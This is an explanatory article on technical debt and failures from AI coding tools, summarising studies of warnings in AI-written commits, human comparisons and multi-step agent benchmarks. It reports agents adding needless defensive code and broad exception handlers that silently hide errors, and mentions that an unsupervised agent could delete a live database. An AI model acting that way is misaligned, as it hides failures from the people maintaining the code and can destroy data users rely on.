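# Technical debt and serious failures from delegating software development to AI coding tools

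## What technical debt is and what is being delegated

In software development, technical debt means choices that save effort now but make later changes take more work. Programmers have used the term since the early 1990s, at first for shortcuts in code written by hand. Since 2022 they have delegated a growing share of the writing to AI coding tools, which turn a half-typed line or a plain-language request into program code. One concern is that these tools may produce code faster than anyone can put it in order, so that every later change takes longer. Another is that some generated code, or an AI agent working with little supervision, may break a system that people rely on, causing an outage, a security breach or data loss.

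### Debt, principal and interest

Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on software for managing short-term investments. His team had grown the product from a working prototype and rewritten its mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds up the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, every minute the team spends on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and he thought the debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

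The principal of a piece of technical debt is the work needed to repair it, and the interest is the extra work it causes until somebody does. Fowler (2019) gives an example in *Technical Debt*. Adding a feature to a program with a confusing internal structure takes six working days, but would take four if the structure were clear. The two extra days are interest. Clearing up the structure would take five days, which is the principal. The repair isn't worthwhile if the program needs only one more feature, since the repair and the feature together take nine days instead of six. With three such features ahead, the repair saves one day, reducing the total from 18 days to 17.

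Unlike a bank loan, which accrues interest over time, technical debt accrues it only when somebody has to work with the affected code, so an ugly but stable part of a program can be left alone for years with almost no extra work. Fowler also concedes that nobody can measure the extra hours objectively and that programmers estimate them poorly. Allman, in *Managing Technical Debt*, adds another difference that matters a good deal when people delegate the writing of code: whoever takes on the debt can usually leave others to deal with the consequences, such as later programmers, support staff or users.

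Many programmers came to use the term for any sloppy code, and Cunningham objected. In a 2009 video, which Kim and Wang transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he described the debt as a gap between the way a program is organised and what its makers have since learned about the problem. He never favoured writing code poorly. He wanted programmers to write down their current understanding as cleanly as they could, even if it was partial, so that the next person could see what they were thinking and rework it. Code that a person has accepted from an AI tool without reading fits this account badly, because the person had no understanding of it to record. Whether such code takes more work to maintain has to be tested by experiment.

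### From request to release

A program consists largely of text files, and a team keeps a project's files and their history in a repository. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the route a change usually takes on GitHub, a website where programmers store projects and work on them together.

Suppose an online shop wants to accept gift cards. Somebody adds the request to the project's task list as an "issue", and the team agrees on what to build. A programmer opens a branch, a separate line of work on the code, so that unfinished edits don't affect anyone else. The programmer saves commits along the way. Each commit records one change with a brief description, and the team can reverse it later.

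While working, the programmer runs tests, which are small programs that run part of the shop's code and compare the result with the right answer. For instance, a 20-euro gift card used on a 50-euro order must leave 30 euros to pay. Older tests matter as much as new ones because they catch regressions, which are failures of something that worked before. If the test for ordinary card payments passed yesterday and fails today, the gift-card work has caused a regression.

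Once the branch seems ready, the programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it enters the project. During code review, a reviewer reads the change, asks questions and may request modifications. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes and is responsible for keeping the project working, then merges the branch into the main version. Later the team packages the main version as a numbered release and puts it into production, the live system and data that users depend on.

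Mistakes become harder to undo as code moves toward release. Before the merge, a team can discard the branch. After release, it can still revert the commit, but that does not restore customer records the faulty version deleted or make exposed records private again.

### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools by how far through this process they go. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code as the programmer types, came first. The first such tool that programmers adopted widely was GitHub Copilot, in June 2022. The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, decides how the pieces fit together, and carries out every later step as before.

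Early in 2025 several products turned into coding agents, which are AI models that read files, write code and run commands over many steps to finish a task. With an interactive agent, such as Cursor or Claude Code in its usual mode, the programmer describes the task and watches as the agent edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The programmer approves or rejects the edits and remains responsible for adding them to the project.

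Autonomous agents don't need anyone at the screen. GitHub introduced its own on May 19, 2025. A programmer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague, and the agent starts a virtual computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, changes it, runs tests and places its commits in a draft pull request. The programmer can then ask for revisions or merge it. The two kinds of agent overlap, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. In practice, the two kinds differ in the size of the task and how closely somebody supervises it.

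So the human share of the work shifts from writing to judging. In Demirer and colleagues' economic model, the code or pull requests a tool generates are worth nothing until a person has spent time reviewing them, unless the tool is good enough to need no checking. Actual projects are less strict. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* covers 268 pull requests by agents that established projects merged between mid-July and mid-August 2026, and 54.5% of them had no human reviewer on GitHub other than the author. The rate varied widely by tool, with people reviewing about 80% of the pull requests from GitHub Copilot and 32% of those from Codex. The count misses anyone who read the code on their own machine before submitting it, so some pull requests counted as unreviewed may have been read.

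Vibe coding, the most extensive form of delegation, means building software by instructing an AI and accepting its code with little or no reading. Products such as Replit and Lovable cater mainly to non-programmers, many of whom could not judge the code if they read it.

### How much code AI writes

The best-known figure comes from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. The share had been 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Surveys across many employers give lower numbers. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reported 47% from the 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming software. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at 30%* reports 30% of merged code,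 based on estimates from developers at more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026.

These numbers measure different things. Google's covers a single firm, while DX's relies on people's own estimates of their work. The share also depends on what counts as code. At Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code entering production by the second quarter of 2026, and the company's leadership put the share above 90% when scripts and experiments were included, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares several such figures and warns that averaging them would not give an industry-wide share.

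Researchers who study public projects cannot ask every author whether they used AI, so they look for traces of it. Some agents sign their commits with a name or e-mail address, and *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) searched for these signatures. A signature is firm evidence that an agent contributed to a commit, but the method misses AI code that a person submitted under their own name alone. Amplifying found an agent's trace in 21% of 600 recent public pull requests, so that figure is better read as a minimum for the sample.

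By October 2026, Pichai thought the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead, according to *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026). The percentage does show how much code there is to check, but it doesn't measure the quality of that code.

### What the basic measures can detect

Researchers cannot observe interest directly, so they measure signs of it. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, distinguish measures of the code, such as complexity or duplication, from measures of how people work on it, such as how much rework a pull request needs before a project accepts it. Code measures are easy to compute for thousands of projects. Measures of how people work come closer to capturing the extra work that debt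 causes, but they can also change for other reasons, such as stricter reviewing.

Static analysis, which belongs to the first kind, automatically inspects code without running it and uses rules to flag likely faults. Liu and colleagues applied it to each file just before and just after an AI-written commit. If a new warning appeared on a line the commit had changed, they attributed it to the commit. The warnings fall into three classes: correctness errors, security risks, and code smells, which make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily make it fail.

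Two of their examples show how much the seriousness of a warning can vary. In Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the name. The program hit an error when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. In another project, Copilot wrote a line that passes a command to the operating system in a way that can let an attacker add a second command. The command was fixed text, so an attacker could not change it, but the pattern would have been dangerous if a later programmer had copied it for text that users type in. Static analysis flags both lines, and they count equally in a simple tally of warnings.

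Static analysis has no record of what the program is for. It can spot an undefined name, but not a gift card that takes 20% off the bill instead of 20 euros. Tests can catch that mistake if their author thought to check for it. But if an AI tool misreads the request and writes both the code and the tests, the same misreading can end up in both.

The fact that a program runs is even weaker evidence. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared agents with chatbots on statistical programming. The agents removed almost all of the loud failures, in which a script stops or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script finishes and returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining errors could therefore be noticed only by checking the answer. The tasks came from economics, so the proportions may well differ in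 other software, such as a web shop.

Complexity measures address how hard code is to follow. One of them, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A function (a named block of code that does one job) with no decisions in it scores 1, and each yes-or-no decision adds 1. A function that works out a delivery fee by checking whether the order is large, whether the address is abroad and whether the customer is a member scores 4. Those three checks have 8 possible combinations of results, and each further check doubles that number, which is why long chains of conditions are so hard to test fully.

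Code can get a high complexity score simply because the rules it implements, such as tax rules, are intricate. A low score can also mislead. If a tool pastes the same simple function into ten files, each copy gets a low score, but anyone who later corrects the function has to find all ten. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity in its already complex functions, at least covers the whole program.

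### Slow costs and sudden failures

Technical debt creates extra maintenance work that builds up over months, mostly for the people who change the code, while a production failure affects users immediately. Either can occur without the other. The missing constant in librealsense stopped a program but left almost no technical debt, because adding one line fixed it. A clumsily written program may run correctly for a decade if nobody needs to change it. An agent with access to a live database can delete it without writing any bad code.

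Neglect sometimes does lead to failure. The evidence is good in the case of CalMail, the e-mail system of the University of California, Berkeley, because the debt, the decision to carry it and the way it led to an outage are all on record. Allman recounts that the university knew the system was near capacity, but its chief information officer had decided against a million-dollar upgrade because a replacement was due within twelve months. In November 2011, one disk failed and another soon after, during unusually heavy use, and the system went down because rebuilding the storage needed capacity that it did not have. The officer said afterwards that the upgrade might have avoided the crisis.

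An outage at a company that uses AI heavily is much weaker evidence. If AI writes three quarters of a firm's new code, and that code fails as often as code written by people, it will still cause about three quarters of the failures from new code. To attribute a failure to technical debt from AI, an investigator has to find the change that caused it and show that an AI tool wrote that change. The investigator also has to show that earlier shortcuts made the fault more likely or harder to catch, because otherwise it may be an ordinary mistake.

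## The faults AI tools leave in individual changes

About one in eleven commits that carry an AI tool's signature adds at least one new static-analysis warning. Liu and colleagues counted these warnings in 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects. Most concern untidy code, such as unused variables, but a small share point to code that would crash or that an attacker might exploit. People also write code that triggers warnings, so we can't tell from this count alone whether delegating the work made the code worse. In real projects, AI code had somewhat fewer warnings per line than human code in one comparison and somewhat more in another. The kinds of fault also differed between AI and human code.

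### How the count works

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub, for signed commits from January 2024 to March 2026. A line in the commit description that credits a tool as co-author also counted as a signature. The search found 587,118 candidate projects, and the researchers kept the 12,770 with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to show approval. They then copied the full history of each project, ran the same search on every commit, and selected the projects with AI commits and code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They limited the analysis to the five tools with more than 10,000 commits each. Claude and GitHub Copilot account for about 85% of the commits, and Cursor, Devin and Gemini for the rest.

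They then compared the warnings before and after each commit, using Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep for security risks in all three languages. They left out tests, documentation and code copied from elsewhere.

If a commit inserts two lines at the top of a file, an old warning on line 40 moves to line 42, and simply subtracting one list of warnings from the other would count it as new. So the researchers first paired warnings that had the same rule and message and were on the same line or one nearby. They counted an unpaired warning in the newer version as introduced only if it was on a changed line, and an unpaired warning in the older version as fixed.

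Finally, they looked for each introduced warning in the project's latest version. They tracked renamed files and matched each warning by its rule and the surrounding code, since its line number might have changed again.

Two of the researchers checked samples of the results by hand. All 99 of the commits they could verify came from the tool named in the signature. Of 99 warnings, 85.9% pointed to a real issue. The label for whether a warning had survived to the latest version was correct 84.8% of the time. Errors of this size matter little for the broad pattern, but they are large enough to obscure a difference of a few percent.

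### What the warnings pointed to

The AI commits introduced 484,366 warnings, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness errors and 4.7% were security risks. 91% of the commits introduced no warnings, and the other 27,677 introduced an average of 17.5 each. Correctness errors appeared in 1,650 commits, or about one in 183. More than four fifths of those errors were names that the code used but never defined, and one missing definition can trigger a warning everywhere the name occurs.

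AI commits most often broke the rule against broad exception handlers. An exception is a signal that a program raises when something goes wrong. Code can catch an exception and deal with it, for example by asking the user for another file. A broad handler catches every exception, including those its author never thought of. Liu and colleagues found 41,374 broad handlers.

One was in ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code had rewritten the part that reads stored information about a page from a file. The new code used `except: pass`, which tells Python to ignore any error. If the file was damaged, the program would continue without the data and give no message, making the cause hard to find later. The new code also didn't specify the file's text encoding, so it could behave differently on another computer. A fix followed within hours, in a commit whose title mentions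 review comments from cubic-dev-ai, an automated reviewer.

Firecrawl, which collects text from websites, had a more serious fault for longer. Devin changed a function to pass on a setting called `cache`, which nothing in the function defined. As with the undefined constant in librealsense, the error appeared only when the program reached that line. Devin's commit title describes the commit as a fix that undid an accidental change to the same setting. The maintainer removed the undefined name 42 days later. A routine Pylint check before the merge could have caught the mistake.

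Security warnings are harder to interpret. The most common type, with 8,677 cases, flags code that joins pieces of text into a file path. This is dangerous only if an outsider controls one of the pieces and can direct the program to a private file. The risk was clearer in Microsoft's data-formulator, where Copilot wrote code that inserted a user-supplied table name into a database query, which might have let an attacker add their own commands. The unsafe code stayed in the project for several weeks.

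The share of commits with at least one new warning was 7.5% for Copilot, 9.4% for Devin, 10.9% for Cursor, 11.5% for Claude and 14.8% for Gemini. These figures are a poor guide to which tool writes the cleanest code, because people give the tools different jobs and a tool that makes large commits has more chances to trigger a warning in each one. All five introduced far more code smells than errors or security risks.

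### What AI commits cleaned up and what stayed

AI tools also tidy code. The commits that Liu and colleagues studied removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. That is less than 2% of the number added and well within the study's error, so AI commits probably left the number of code smells about the same. This is still a fairly good result, since new code usually brings new warnings, whoever writes it. However, the study counted a warning as fixed whenever it disappeared, so deleting an old function counted as fixing every warning in it, even if nobody had meant to clean anything up.

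The balance was worse for errors and security risks. AI commits added more correctness errors than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tools do well at simple, repetitive tidying and less well at changes that require understanding how the program behaves. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a project that was growing and adding features that handle files, databases and user input.

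Of the 464,900 introduced warnings that the researchers could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present in the latest version. Older warnings were about as likely to remain as newer ones, with 22.8% of those more than nine months old still present, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. This suggests that teams were not steadily working through the backlog. Most warnings that disappear seem to do so early, and those that last beyond the first few months may stay for a long time. For example, a web request with no time limit that Devin added in December 2024 was still there when the researchers looked. Such a request can leave a program waiting forever if the other computer never answers.

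The study counts a warning as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, so some warnings disappeared without being fixed. It also covers commits on every branch, so some of the missing warnings may have been in drafts that nobody merged. The number of surviving warnings passed 100,000 by February 2026, largely because AI commits had increased sharply. More than half of the tracked warnings were less than three months old.

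Liu and colleagues describe all of these warnings as technical debt, even those that take a minute to fix, such as an unused variable. The surviving warnings give a rough idea of how much work it would take to fix the faults, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how much extra work the faults cause if they stay in the code.

### How human code compares

The share of AI commits with new warnings, 9.1%, is hard to interpret without the same figure for human commits. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison group because unsigned commits can contain AI code too. Three other research groups handled this problem in different ways.

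One solution is to compare AI code with human code written before the project adopted AI. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for programmers' comments saying that a tool such as ChatGPT wrote the function below. They matched 36,855 such functions and similar blocks with code written before the same project's first known AI commit, in the same language and usually of similar length. When they checked 100 of the functions by hand, 87 were AI-generated.

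In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) identified AI commits by their signatures, as Liu and colleagues did. They compared signed and unsigned commits within 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Any AI code among the unsigned commits probably makes the measured differences smaller than the true ones.

Google has the best records of authorship. Its editing tools log whether a person or an AI produced each piece of text as it enters the file. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used these logs to sort 10.46 million lines of C++ into AI and human code. They counted warnings in the code as submitted after review. The table shows how often AI code triggered each type of warning relative to human code, where 1.00 means equally often.

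| Comparison | Type of warning | AI rate relative to human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | All types | 0.74 |
| Mao and colleagues | High-risk | 0.99 |
| Tran and colleagues | Correctness and safety | 0.94 |
| Tran and colleagues | Maintainability and readability | 1.08 |
| Tran and colleagues | Efficiency | 1.23 |
| Xia and Miller | Security | 1.14 |
| Xia and Miller | High-severity security | 1.51 |

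All the rates are per line of code. Most of the ratios are fairly close to 1, which gives little support to the fear that AI fills ordinary projects with far more faults per line. The exception is the 1.51 for severe security warnings, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.99 for high-risk ones. The two comparisons used different scanners and, to a large extent, different AI tools. Most of the code in Mao and colleagues' sample came from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and someone who pastes in a function and labels it may have read it more carefully than someone who merges an agent's work. Results in their sample also varied by language, with AI code having more high-risk warnings than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

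Rates per line also don't account for the size of a change. At Google, the median AI-generated change touched 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human change. Even at equal rates per line, a typical AI change would produce well over twice as many warnings to sort out. But Mao and colleagues found that AI commits were smaller than human ones, as one might expect when people paste in single functions.

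Earlier comparisons under more artificial conditions were less favorable to AI. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025), AI solutions broke significantly more code-smell rules on average than human ones, and quality fell as tasks became more complex. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes the AI code as simpler but more repetitive, with more high-severity security faults. Mao and colleagues plausibly suggest that the gap arises because people on real projects reject some of the AI's output, ask for changes and edit the rest. If so, their figures describe AI code under human supervision and may not hold for projects that merge an agent's output without reading it.

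### Where the faults differ

Google's results show that code with a similar total number of warnings can have a different mix of them. Two categories account for 82% of the excess warnings in its AI-generated C++. One consists almost entirely of problems with header files, which let one C++ file use code in others. AI code more often included unnecessary headers, left out necessary ones, or put definitions in the wrong place. The other is needless copying of data, often where the program could have passed on the original.

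Tran and colleagues also found about twice as many hand-written loops in the AI code, and fewer calls to the standard library, which experts have already tuned for speed. This may increase the computing power and memory the code uses. Over the year, computing use grew to 1.31 times its starting level in functions written mostly by AI, compared with 1.25 times in those written mostly by humans. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level in the mostly AI functions and 1.25 times in the mostly human ones. The researchers compared functions that programmers had edited a similar amount, but AI may still have worked on functions that were growing faster anyway. A program that wastes memory still gives the right answers, so its tests and users are unlikely to reveal the problem.

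At Google, the build (the automated process that turns code into a working program) failed about 1.3 times as often for AI-generated changes as for human ones. After changes were merged, however, engineers reverted the AI-generated ones slightly less often, at about 0.9 times the human rate. Google's checks seem to stop most of the gross errors, though the changes take more attempts. In a project without such checks, the same errors would go straight into the code.

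The choice of AI model can matter more than whether an AI or a person wrote the code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), Pylint found 429,247 defects in the human-written Python code, more than in the code from ChatGPT and one other model but fewer than in the code from Qwen. Over 56% of the defects in the human code concerned interfaces, the points where parts of a program connect. The AI code had more problems with values that a function receives or stores but never uses. Qwen's code had 213,264 unused arguments and ChatGPT's had 32,992.

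Error handling stands out in several of these studies. Broad exception handlers top Liu and colleagues' list, and Mao and colleagues found that exception-handling problems made up a larger share of the warnings in AI code than in human code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists error handling and input checking among the clearest differences between agent and human code. AI tools also guard against dangers that don't exist. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tested eight models in two agent set-ups and found unnecessary defensive work throughout, including in models that were good at the tasks.

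Needless safeguards may look like diligence to a reviewer, and they rarely break a test. But each one adds a branch that the next programmer has to understand. If it also suppresses the error, as in ArchiveBox, it can hide a failure that would otherwise have been obvious.

### Whether AI code needs more repairs

Warnings only predict that code will need attention, so researchers can also track what happens to it. Xia and Miller followed every line that people and agents added to their 182 projects, recorded when a later commit changed or removed it, and classified that commit's purpose. After adjusting for differences between projects and file types, they found that agent lines were no more likely to change than human lines overall. But agent lines received corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines, compared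 with 2.7% of human lines. People made more than half of those fixes to agent code.

The 49% estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from 5% to 112%. It also depends on how Xia and Miller sorted hundreds of thousands of commits into repairs and other work. They used rules based on keywords and file types, with a language model for unclear cases, and the results agreed very well with one author's labels for 100 commits. But Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied the same design to other data in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* and found that the excess of repairs depended on how they classified the commits. When they tested classification methods against 618 human labels, language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, while simple keyword rules did much worse.

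Rahman and colleagues set out to explain why studies of this kind contradict each other. Some report that agent code lasts longer than human code, some that it lasts about as long, and some that people modify it sooner. The researchers analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, varying, for instance, how they followed a line when the code around it moved, and whether each line or each pull request counted once.

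Whether people seem to change Devin's code sooner than human code depends on whether researchers treat each line as independent evidence. Suppose a team rewrites a file and replaces 1,000 lines that Devin wrote. A researcher who treats the lines as independent has 1,000 signs that Devin's code doesn't last, although the team made a single decision. Treating lines as independent, researchers found that people changed Devin's code sooner in 15 of 22 analyses that compared it with human code across projects. When they allowed for lines from the same project changing together, they found this in only 3, no more than after shuffling the labels at random. Code from agents that work under closer supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more analyses than chance would explain.

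Code can last a long time without being good, since a line may survive because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody dares to change it. In Mao and colleagues' sample, commits with AI code received little extra work in the first week but more edits than human commits over the next 90 days, mostly in a small subset that people kept returning to. A study that ended after a week would have missed these later edits.

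None of these comparisons gave people and AI the same tasks. Programmers choose what to delegate, so AI code will look better than it should if they keep the hard parts for themselves, and worse if they hand over the unfamiliar parts. Matching by project, language and length removes only some of this bias.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test. The researchers plan to take problems that programmers fixed before 2021, restore each project to its state just before the fix, and ask agents to solve the same problem without seeing the human solution. They would then measure both versions with the same static analysis. The paper is a registered report, which sets out the method before the work begins, so it has no results yet. Even this design has a weakness, because the projects are public and the models may have seen the human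 fixes during training.

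## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

Most tests of coding agents end before anybody has to change the code again, so they cannot measure the extra work that technical debt causes later. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, an agent receives a real project as its programmers left it and fixes one reported problem. The next task starts from the programmers' code again. An agent that adds a special case to the nearest function therefore scores as well as one that makes the next feature easier to add.

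Several research groups have had agents carry out a series of tasks on one program, each starting from the code the agent left after the previous task. The agents' programs become more tangled as the tasks go on, and agents complete fewer tasks on their own code than on code that people wrote. The evidence so far suggests that the lower completion rate comes mainly from earlier features that already fail when the next task begins, rather than from the tangled code.

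### A program that grows in steps

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new requirement and the code it has already written, but no record of the previous conversation, so it has to work out its earlier decisions from the code.

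One of the problems is to build a tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to search Python files for exact text or a text pattern. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third requires the tool to search by structure, so that the pattern `print($X)` finds a call to `print` whatever the argument is. The fourth requires it to automatically replace the code it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

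An agent that treats every file as plain text can get through the first two checkpoints, but the third needs a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of code. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through the program has to find it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. An agent that handled languages in one place from the start only has to make a fairly small addition for each new language.

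The researchers specified only the commands the program must accept and the output it must produce, and left its internal organisation to the agent. They also hid the tests, because tests can reveal how a program should be organised. The problems would work in any programming language, but the published results cover only Python.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measured the quality of the code separately from whether it worked. Their main measure, structural erosion, starts by giving each function a mass:

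mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root keeps long functions from dominating the result. Doubling a function's complexity doubles its mass, but it takes four times as many lines to do the same. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. The first has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, so its mass is 12 × √100 = 120. The other two have 25 lines each and complexities of 4 and 6, so their masses are 20 and 30. Only the first exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 120/170, or 0.71.

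Now the agent adds a feature by putting six more decisions into the first function, which grows to 144 lines and a complexity of 18. Its mass becomes 18 × 12 = 216, and erosion rises to 216/266, or 0.81. If the agent had put the same six decisions into a new 44-line function with a complexity of 7, erosion would have fallen to about 0.55.

In small programs, a single extra branch can change the score a lot, because a function adds nothing to the numerator at a complexity of 10 but adds its entire mass at 11.

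The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. One pattern is checking whether a list is empty just before a loop that would do nothing with an empty list anyway. The patterns come from agents' output, programming guidelines and common complaints on social media.

### What the agents built

No model completed any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%), where passing meant satisfying every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. It passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, so at 26 of those the new feature worked but at least one earlier test failed. The agents did much better on the core tests, which cover only behaviour that the instructions state or show directly. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the core tests at 67.3% of checkpoints.

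Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 functions at a complexity of 10 or more and ended with 23.7. Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources, is a clear example. Its `main()` function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. The function first used Python's standard parser for command-line options, but the agent later replaced it with its own loop. The loop handled each of seven options in two separate branches, one for `--name value` and one for `--name=value`. All fourteen branches followed the same template, but the agent never moved it into a shared function.

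Most of the growth in verbosity came from this duplication, which grew by 96% over a run. The density of the wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

The average cost of a checkpoint also rose to 2.2 times its starting level by the end. Technical debt seems to explain part of the increase, but some of it would have happened anyway because the programs were larger by then and the later requirements may have been harder.

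For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44 respectively. Popular human projects were no cleaner than obscure ones.

Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, measured across up to 30 commits sampled from each. The researchers calculate that agent code eroded about five times as fast per step, but the steps differ. For agents, a step is a checkpoint that adds a new requirement, while for human projects it is the interval between two sampled commits, which can include anything from a typo fix to months of work.

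The programs also differ. Many of the agents' programs are command-line tools, which tend to accumulate branches in the function that reads the user's options, while many of the human projects are libraries without such a function. So the factor of 2.0 probably misstates, by an unknown amount, the effect of having an agent rather than a human write the code. For a closer match, Coppola and colleagues plan to compare how steeply measures of debt rise from release to release in human and agent versions of the same project.

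### Newer models and better instructions

Models released since then have made little progress on the benchmark. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, which lists current scores, GPT-6 Astra has the highest pass rate by the same strict measure. It passed 32 checkpoints (16.3%), three more than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 14.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 13.3%. The page does not yet list scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

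The newer models write less padding. Verbosity was 0.16 in GPT-6 Astra's best run, slightly below the average for the human projects. The page now lists more patterns of wasteful code than the paper did, however, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. Erosion has improved less. It was 0.56 in the same run, 0.70 for Opus 5.5 and 0.47 for Fable 5.1, all above the human average. These runs used different effort settings, and Opus 5.5 scored 0.50 at a higher setting. The page also includes older runs with special instructions about quality and doesn't label them, so small differences between models mean little.

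Orlanski and colleagues tested two such instructions on three GPT models. The first listed habits to avoid, such as needless code and over-engineering. The second told the agent to write a plan before programming. The paper reports the size of the effect inconsistently. According to the abstract, instructions reduced initial verbosity and erosion by up to a third, while the main text puts the largest reductions at 34.8% for verbosity and 62.3% for erosion. The averages for each model support the higher figure for erosion:

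| Model | Erosion without instructions | Erosion with the list of habits | Reduction in erosion | Reduction in verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 34% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 45% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 58% | 36% |

These averages cover all checkpoints, not just the first. "Up to a third" is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion, which fell by more than half in GPT-5.5's programs. When given the list, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average human project.

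The instructions improved the agents' initial code but did not slow its decline in quality, which averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of habits had better code at the last checkpoint than at the first. Instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

Cleaner code did not help the agents pass more checkpoints. The share they passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the list and 3.6 with the plan. A drop of 2.4 points is about five of the 196 checkpoints, which could easily be chance, but if tangled code were making the agents fail, one would expect the share to have risen.

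### The same task from two starting points

SlopCodeBench results don't show whether agents fail later checkpoints because of their own earlier code or because those checkpoints are harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two explanations by running each later task twice. In one run the agent started from the code the project's programmers had written for the preceding tasks, and in the other from its own code for those tasks. The task, agent, model and hidden tests stayed the same.

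Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes each, such as bug fixes and small features, from 50 Python projects. The researchers first replayed the programmers' own changes in order and confirmed that all earlier tests still passed, except a few the programmers had deliberately made obsolete. Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, then attempted the sequences, each with two models, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs on the second and third tasks.

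Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code than when they started from the programmers' code. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, is 4.1 to 7.2 points. All ten combinations of system and model did worse with their own code, and the gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

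The 5.6-point gap comes from counting a task as solved if the new feature works, even if an older one is broken. When Pan and colleagues also required all tests from earlier tasks to pass, agents succeeded on 33.6% of the later tasks when they started from the programmers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own, a gap of 14.0 points. They then split the tasks by whether the agent's own starting code already failed any of those tests.

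| State of the agent's own starting code | Tasks | Success from programmers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
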